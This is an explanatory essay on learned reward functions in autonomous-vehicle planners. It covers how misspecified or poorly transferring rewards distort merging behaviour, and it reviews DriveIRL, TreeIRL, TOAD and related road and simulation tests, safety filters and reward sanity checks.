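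Deep IRL has to learn the features and their weights together. One demonstration of moving a cup around a laptop could fit a preference for keeping the cup upright or for curved movements as well as it fits a preference for avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues report that FERL needed less data than deep IRL trained on raw inputs and that its rewards generalised better. FERL usually did better when people taught every feature from scratch, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in a simulator.

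Teaching features separately also applies to driving, and Bobu and colleagues give the example of passengers who care about speed in curves. Collecting the traces would be harder. A trace for closeness would have to begin with two cars almost touching, so it would have to be recorded in a simulator, where the novices' features were noisiest. FERL's features also depend only on the current situation, so learning a feature for jerk would require adding recent accelerations to the inputs.

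Even when the features are taught perfectly, their weights are still undetermined. If closeness and lateral acceleration always rose together in demonstrations from a roundabout, it would remain unclear how much weight each feature should get.

Comparing whole drives requires less of the teacher. Whereas DriveIRL feeds chosen features into a network, Katz and colleagues (2021) added a feature computed by a neural network to a list of hand-written driving features. People chose the better of two trajectories, and their choices trained both the network and the feature weights. The features predicted people's choices better with the learned one included than without it. A learned feature can make up for something the engineer forgot, but it can also pick up a misleading cue, as the learned rewards did in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. A planner could limit that risk by capping how much the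 learned feature can add to the score, so that it can decide between similar drives but cannot outweigh a large penalty for closeness.

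## What a failed transfer does inside a vehicle's planner

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is driving down an unfamiliar freeway ramp with a reward learned on another kind of road. Several times a second, its planner generates candidate trajectories, discards those that fail a safety check and scores the rest. The vehicle follows the first part of the best-scoring trajectory, and then the planner starts again. A wrong reward distorts the scores, so it can cause a new error in every cycle.

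If the reward penalises closeness too heavily for this road, the planner may score waiting slightly higher than merging each time it chooses. No single decision to wait looks unreasonable, but the car eventually reaches the end of the ramp and has to stop. It then needs a much larger gap to merge. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it takes 12.5 seconds to reach 25 m/s, and a freeway car travelling at that speed gains 156 metres on it in that time. The gap behind the merging car therefore has to be over six seconds long, when two seconds might have been enough at full speed.

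If the penalty is too light, the planner accepts gaps that people would reject. Suppose the car merges at a steady 20 m/s, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 28 m/s. The driver behind has to brake at 2.1 m/s² to avoid a collision, or at 4.6 m/s² after taking a second to react. The merging car rides smoothly, so its own acceleration and jerk features score very well. Wu and colleagues' merging reward, which puts tiny weights on the gap features, could easily rank this merge first.

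### Searching harder for a high score

The harm also depends on how many trajectories the planner compares. Suppose one safe candidate scores 0 and every dangerous candidate should score −3, but the learned reward adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each dangerous candidate's score. With ten dangerous candidates, the chance that at least one outscores the safe one is about 1%. With 100 it is 13%, and with 1,000 it is 74%. The reward is equally accurate in all three cases, but a longer list is more likely to include a dangerous candidate whose error is large enough for the planner to choose it.

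Real errors aren't independent, because similar drives tend to get similar errors. If the planner searches step by step for higher scores, this can make things worse, because shared errors can lead it far from ordinary driving. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments came from optimising a learned reward in this way.

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOAD, a search method that works with existing planners. It starts from the planner's chosen trajectory and generates 64 random variations of its acceleration and turning. A learned scorer rates them, and the eight best determine where the next 64 are drawn from. This repeats for five rounds, or 100 for planners that choose from a long fixed list. The scorer does the same job in the planner as a reward inferred from demonstrations, but it learned to estimate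 benchmark scores instead.

With a suitable scorer, the search raised the scores of all seven planners tested on the first version of NAVSIM, by 0.1 to 4.1 points, and all six tested on the harder second version, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. It also raised the strongest planner's score in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, on scenes from three of four datasets. On the fourth, the score fell from 44.2 to 42.8 because the car drove more cautiously.

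The same search was harmful with other scorers. The table gives scores on the second version of NAVSIM for two of the planners, iPad and DrivoR. Xu and colleagues borrowed the scorer of another planner, GTRS-A.

| | iPad | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 34.7 | 54.6 |
| GTRS-A's scorer re-ranks the planner's candidates | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| GTRS-A's scorer guides the search | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| DrivoR's scorer guides the search | 49.8 | 56.3 |

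GTRS-A's scorer barely lowered iPad's score when it only ranked iPad's existing candidates, but searching with it lowered the score by almost a third. Testing the scorer on ranking alone would not have revealed this. Xu and colleagues suggest that the scorer failed because it was trained on a fixed list of trajectories, whereas DrivoR's was trained on freely generated ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same scorer on each kind of trajectory.

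Even DrivoR's scorer had errors that the search could exploit. When this scorer guided iPad's search, performance peaked after five rounds and then declined. Across three planners, the search worsened the vehicle's performance in 18% to 35% of scenes, depending on the planner and benchmark. Most of these losses were small reductions in progress, but severe losses affected 5% to 17% of scenes on the harder benchmark.

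Two safeguards prevented most of the damage from the unsuitable scorers. The search stopped when the scorer's confidence in its best candidates fell below 80% of its starting value, and the planner accepted the new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. With GTRS-A's scorer, the safeguards raised DrivoR's score from 24.7 to 54.2. DrivoR scored 54.6 without the search, so the search still didn't help, but the bad reward no longer did much harm.

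A planner can also limit the search from the start. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) trains a fast generator to imitate a larger planner while staying close to recorded human drives. A learned critic then picks the best of a limited number of candidates. The paper reports the highest overall score among learning-based planners on interPlan, a benchmark of rare interactive situations. A generator like this gives the critic fewer absurd drives to overrate, but on a new ramp it may also fail to produce the merge the car needs.

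### DriveIRL in Las Vegas

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned reward into a real car at Motional, a self-driving company. Their planner, DriveIRL, combines hand-crafted features with a neural-network scorer. It generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories by following the lane at different constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A safety filter removes some, and the network scores the rest.

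The network has about 88,700 parameters and receives six groups of features: time to collision, the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead, maximum jerk, maximum lateral acceleration, adherence to the speed limit, and how smoothly the candidate continues the last second of driving. It converts each group to a number between −1 and 1, taking the other groups into account, and adds the numbers using learned weights. No group can therefore add or subtract more than its weight. This limits the harm from one misleading feature, but it also limits the penalty for an imminent crash, which is a good reason to have a separate filter.

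The data came from 182,032 recordings of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours, and three fifths were for training. The researchers removed recordings with lane changes because they mainly wanted the planner to learn to follow other vehicles. They fitted the network with maximum-entropy IRL, using the generator's candidates to compute Z.

To see what each part contributed, they changed one thing at a time and simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes. The other vehicles followed their recorded trajectories and did not react.

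| Version | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| No time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| No information on the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| No link to the last second of driving | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Possibly unsafe demonstrations | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 |

Without the hand-written time-to-collision feature, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055, even though the network had trained on hundreds of hours of driving. The network still received the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and dividing distance by relative speed gives the time to collision with that vehicle. Either the network did not learn this division, or the feature mattered mainly because it also covered other road users, such as cars cutting in.

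The recorded human drives had no collisions, so the last row doesn't mean that the human drivers were dangerous. For training, DriveIRL replaces each human drive with the most similar candidate from its generator. (Training on the exact human drive made the planner's ride much less comfortable, probably because the recorded drives look different from the candidates.) But the most similar candidate may be unsafe even when the human's drive was safe, for instance because it stops a metre later. The full system removes possibly unsafe candidates before choosing the replacement. Skipping this step raised the collision rate to 0.036.

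The filter assumes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. It discards the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres. For two cars travelling at the same steady speed, this works out to a minimum gap of about 35 metres at 15 m/s and 71 metres at 25 m/s.

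In 3,000 simulated test scenes, adding the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006. Progress fell from 0.986 to 0.971 and comfort from 0.830 to 0.815. The intelligent driver model, which uses no learned reward, had a collision rate of 0.005.

The researchers then drove the system on the Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where takeovers were mandatory. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were mandatory. These distances are too short to show much. At the rate seen without the filter, we would expect 1.6 takeovers for undesired behaviour in 6.9 miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in five.

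### Searching with one reward and choosing with another

Three years later, the same company ran a longer road test. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the learned scorer but replaced DriveIRL's generator with a tree search. The search chooses one of five values for the car's jerk every half second over an eight-second horizon. It runs 400 times per plan and explores branches more often if they have earned a high reward so far. The reward is hand-written and has terms for jerk, acceleration, speed, collisions and clearance. The search passes 100 promising trajectories to a scorer learned from 1,360 hours of human driving, which picks the most human-like.

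The hand-written reward therefore largely determines whether the car slows down or speeds up, and the learned reward determines how. This sensibly limits the effect of a learned reward that may be wrong, because it can only select among drives that the search already favoured. But if the hand-written reward is wrong on a new road, few good drives are left to select from.

Tomov and colleagues tested four planners on public roads in the Las Vegas area. "Search only" is TreeIRL without the learned scorer.

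| | Search only | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | none in 115.8 | 5.85 | 2.84 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |

The 500-plus miles in the paper's abstract are the total for all four planners, and TreeIRL drove half of them. Comparing TreeIRL with the search alone gives the best estimate of what the learned reward added. Both had 15 safety takeovers, but TreeIRL drove more than twice as far, which is fairly good evidence that the learned reward helped, at least on these roads.

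The filter cut DriveIRL's rate of safety takeovers by nearly 80%, but it also doubled the rate of slow-driving reports and made discomfort more common. Tomov and colleagues explain that the candidates left after filtering may be too similar to include a comfortable one, and that the filter sometimes removes every candidate.

The paper also describes TreeIRL as close to two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. This is right for failures to respond to the vehicle ahead, which happened every 2.57 miles with DriveIRL and never with TreeIRL. For safety takeovers overall, the ratio is about 12.5. All 45 of DriveIRL's takeovers fit the paper's three categories (the vehicle ahead, cut-ins and traffic lights), but only 4 of TreeIRL's 15 do. The paper doesn't give causes for the other 11.

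Takeovers also depend partly on the driver's judgement. When the researchers replayed them in simulation without the driver stepping in, a substantial number did not end in a collision. The two systems used different software to turn the chosen trajectory into motion, so some of the difference between them may not come from planning.

Neither system's reward has been shown to transfer to merging or to another city, because both systems only followed lanes in the Las Vegas area. Merging would also expose a weakness in TreeIRL's predictions, because its search assumes that other vehicles will follow fixed paths whatever the car does. On a busy ramp, drivers often make room only once the merging car has started to move over. The car waits if the predicted paths leave no room, and if they do leave room, it relies on space that may never open up.

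### Better scores, worse driving

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 published planners on frames from a 13.2-kilometre downtown drive, recorded with a new vehicle in a new city. On an extended version of the NAVSIM formula, the human driver scored 0.913 and the planners scored between 0.646 and 0.782. The planners' most common failure was planning to drive into a stationary car ahead when a queue started to move. Nine of the 13 did this in at least half of the frames where the vehicle was waiting in a queue.

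Part of the loss came from the camera rather than from poor judgement about driving. When Zhu and colleagues converted the images to look as if they came from the camera that another planner had trained with, that planner's score on the whole drive rose from 0.623 to 0.691, even though its learned preferences had not changed.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test in HUGSIM, using DrivoR without retraining it. Before they added any search, DrivoR's driving score was 17.7 on scenes from one dataset and 44.2 on scenes from another. The datasets differ in cameras and traffic as well as location, so these scores do not isolate the effect of a new location either.

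Zhu and colleagues then adapted the additional planner to the new city. They first trained it to imitate local driving and then compared ways of improving it with a reward. The closed-loop test used 90 simulated events of four seconds each.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
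| Imitation, then a reward for the planned trajectory | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then a reward for the resulting drive | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Rewarding the planned trajectory gave the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop success. After this training, the first part of each plan was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Making the first part of recorded human drives 1 m/s faster changed the reward's score by less than 0.001 on average, so the reward did little to discourage this error. But the car carries out only the first half second of each plan before making a new one, so it repeats the error each time. In four seconds it would do so about seven times, and could gain almost 5 m/s if nothing corrected it.

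The method in the last row runs the planner repeatedly, updates the car's speed and position after each step, and rewards the resulting drive. It also rewards initial speed changes that stay within the range of human driving. This removed the tendency to speed up.

The result has limits. The researchers chose half of the 90 events because the released planner did badly on them in the open-loop test, and the drop from 84.4% to 78.1% amounts to fewer than six events. When they repeated the training on NAVSIM, rewarding the planned trajectory raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. The reward was also a hand-written formula, so this is not an example of a learned reward failing to transfer. But a learned reward could easily have the same fault, and an open-loop test would not reveal it. The mean Euclidean distance, for example, averages over the whole trajectory, although the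 car drives only the beginning.

### What a safety filter misses

A safety filter is valuable mainly because it doesn't depend on the learned reward. If the reward puts too little weight on keeping a gap, a rule like DriveIRL's still removes candidate trajectories that would come too close to the vehicle ahead.

As Phan-Minh and colleagues describe it, though, that rule checks only the vehicle in front, and a merge can also endanger the driver behind. The car that joins 15 metres ahead of faster traffic would pass if the lane in front of it was clear. A filter for ramps would also have to calculate how hard the driver behind must brake, and reject merges that require too much braking.

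A safety filter can also be wrong about where other vehicles are. Zhu and colleagues ran PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules, in simulated events on the same streets. It caused collisions in 6.9% of the events when it had the exact positions of all vehicles, and in 25.8% when the positions came from a published camera-based detector developed for a different set of cameras. Correcting the detector for the new cameras reduced this to 15.2%. The planner's rules were the same each time. A safety filter that used the same detector would be wrong about the same vehicles, and on an unfamiliar road the cameras, traffic and preferences can all be different.

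Predicting what other drivers will do next is another source of error. DriveIRL's filter avoids some of this error by assuming that everyone brakes hard, which is usually pessimistic for a vehicle ahead. For a vehicle behind, the same assumption would be dangerously optimistic, because it would let the car merge in front of a driver who doesn't brake.

A filter also can't correct excess caution, because it can only remove candidates. If the reward favours waiting, the car will still wait. DriveIRL's rule would probably make the problem worse on a busy freeway, where a gap of 71 metres to the car ahead may be rare. Correcting excess caution requires a better reward or better candidates.

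### Testing the reward before it drives

Engineers can find some faults in a reward without driving the car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks and apply them to published rewards for reinforcement learning. One check compares the scores a reward gives to two drives when almost everyone would agree which drive is better. For example, a car that stays parked should score higher than one that sets off and crashes halfway. Of the nine rewards that could be checked this way, seven scored the crash higher.

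Another check asks how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose completing a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway costs 100. Driving is then worthwhile as long as there are more than ten completed trips for every crash, which is one crash per 105 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about a million points. Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the same nine rewards. None of them demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the strictest would have accepted crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

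Comparing pairs also works on TreeIRL's hand-written reward. A car loses about 21 points before scaling for standing still for eight seconds where the speed limit is 13 m/s, and 250 for hitting a stationary car at 5 m/s. At 1 m/s the collision penalty is only 10, less than the penalty for waiting. But a separate clearance term adds a penalty of up to 40 points for every half second spent almost touching the car ahead, so the reward still discourages a gentle bump.

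Those nine rewards were hand-written, but a learned reward needs these checks at least as much, especially if its training included no collisions, as with Wu and colleagues' reward. An engineer can also write pairs for a particular ramp, such as merging into an ample gap versus a tight one, or merging smoothly versus stopping at the end. This needs a map and some simulated traffic, but no demonstrations from that ramp.

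Passing such checks is weak evidence for a neural network, which can rank every chosen pair correctly and still fail on the next.

### Held-out roads and unfamiliar scenes

Closed-loop tests on road types absent from the training data can reveal faults that no one thought to check for, but an average over ordinary driving can hide them. Tomov and colleagues simulated 7,051 scenes, and all four planners they later tested on the road had a collision rate of 0.01. In the 134 hardest cut-ins, the rate was 0.34 for DriveIRL, 0.16 for DriveIRL with the filter and 0.19 for TreeIRL. An average could also hide failures at merges, so testers should report results for each type of road separately.

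Testers also have to decide whose fault a collision is. In simulations where other cars replay their recorded movements, a car behind may hit the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle is slower than the human was. Tomov and colleagues therefore treat rear collisions as a sign of slow driving. That makes sense when the ego vehicle is following a lane. After a merge, though, a rear collision may mean that the ego vehicle cut someone off, so a closed-loop test of merging should record how hard the simulated drivers have to brake.

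It should also count unnecessary waiting. Zhu and colleagues record a stall when the car stops without a good reason and has covered less than half the distance the human did. The released planner stalled in 10% of the events, more than twice as often as it collided.

On public roads, takeovers are the usual measure, and their number depends on how readily the safety driver intervenes. When Knox and colleagues wrote in 2021, California required companies to report both collisions and the distance driven between disengagements, which include takeovers. They point out that a safety driver who intervenes readily shortens that distance but prevents collisions. The two figures therefore need to be read together.

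Since no test can include every road, the car should also detect when a scene is unlike its training data. The simplest method compares each feature with its range in training. This would catch the earlier freeway ramp, where the speed feature went far beyond its roundabout values. It would miss a ramp where every feature is within its usual range but the combination is new, such as a tight gap with no lateral acceleration.

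Fitting several rewards to the same demonstrations could catch that case. For example, the three rewards that matched on every roundabout drive differed on the tight gap on the straight ramp, a warning that the data do not determine the answer. The method works only if the fitted rewards differ. With an L2 penalty, every fit in that example would produce the same reward, so the results would match on the ramp even though the data do not determine the answer there.

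The car then needs a safe response. Slowing down is natural under uncertainty, but on a ramp it leads to merging from a standstill, which needs a six-second gap. A warning is most useful before the car enters the ramp, while it can still take another route or give a human driver plenty of time to take over.
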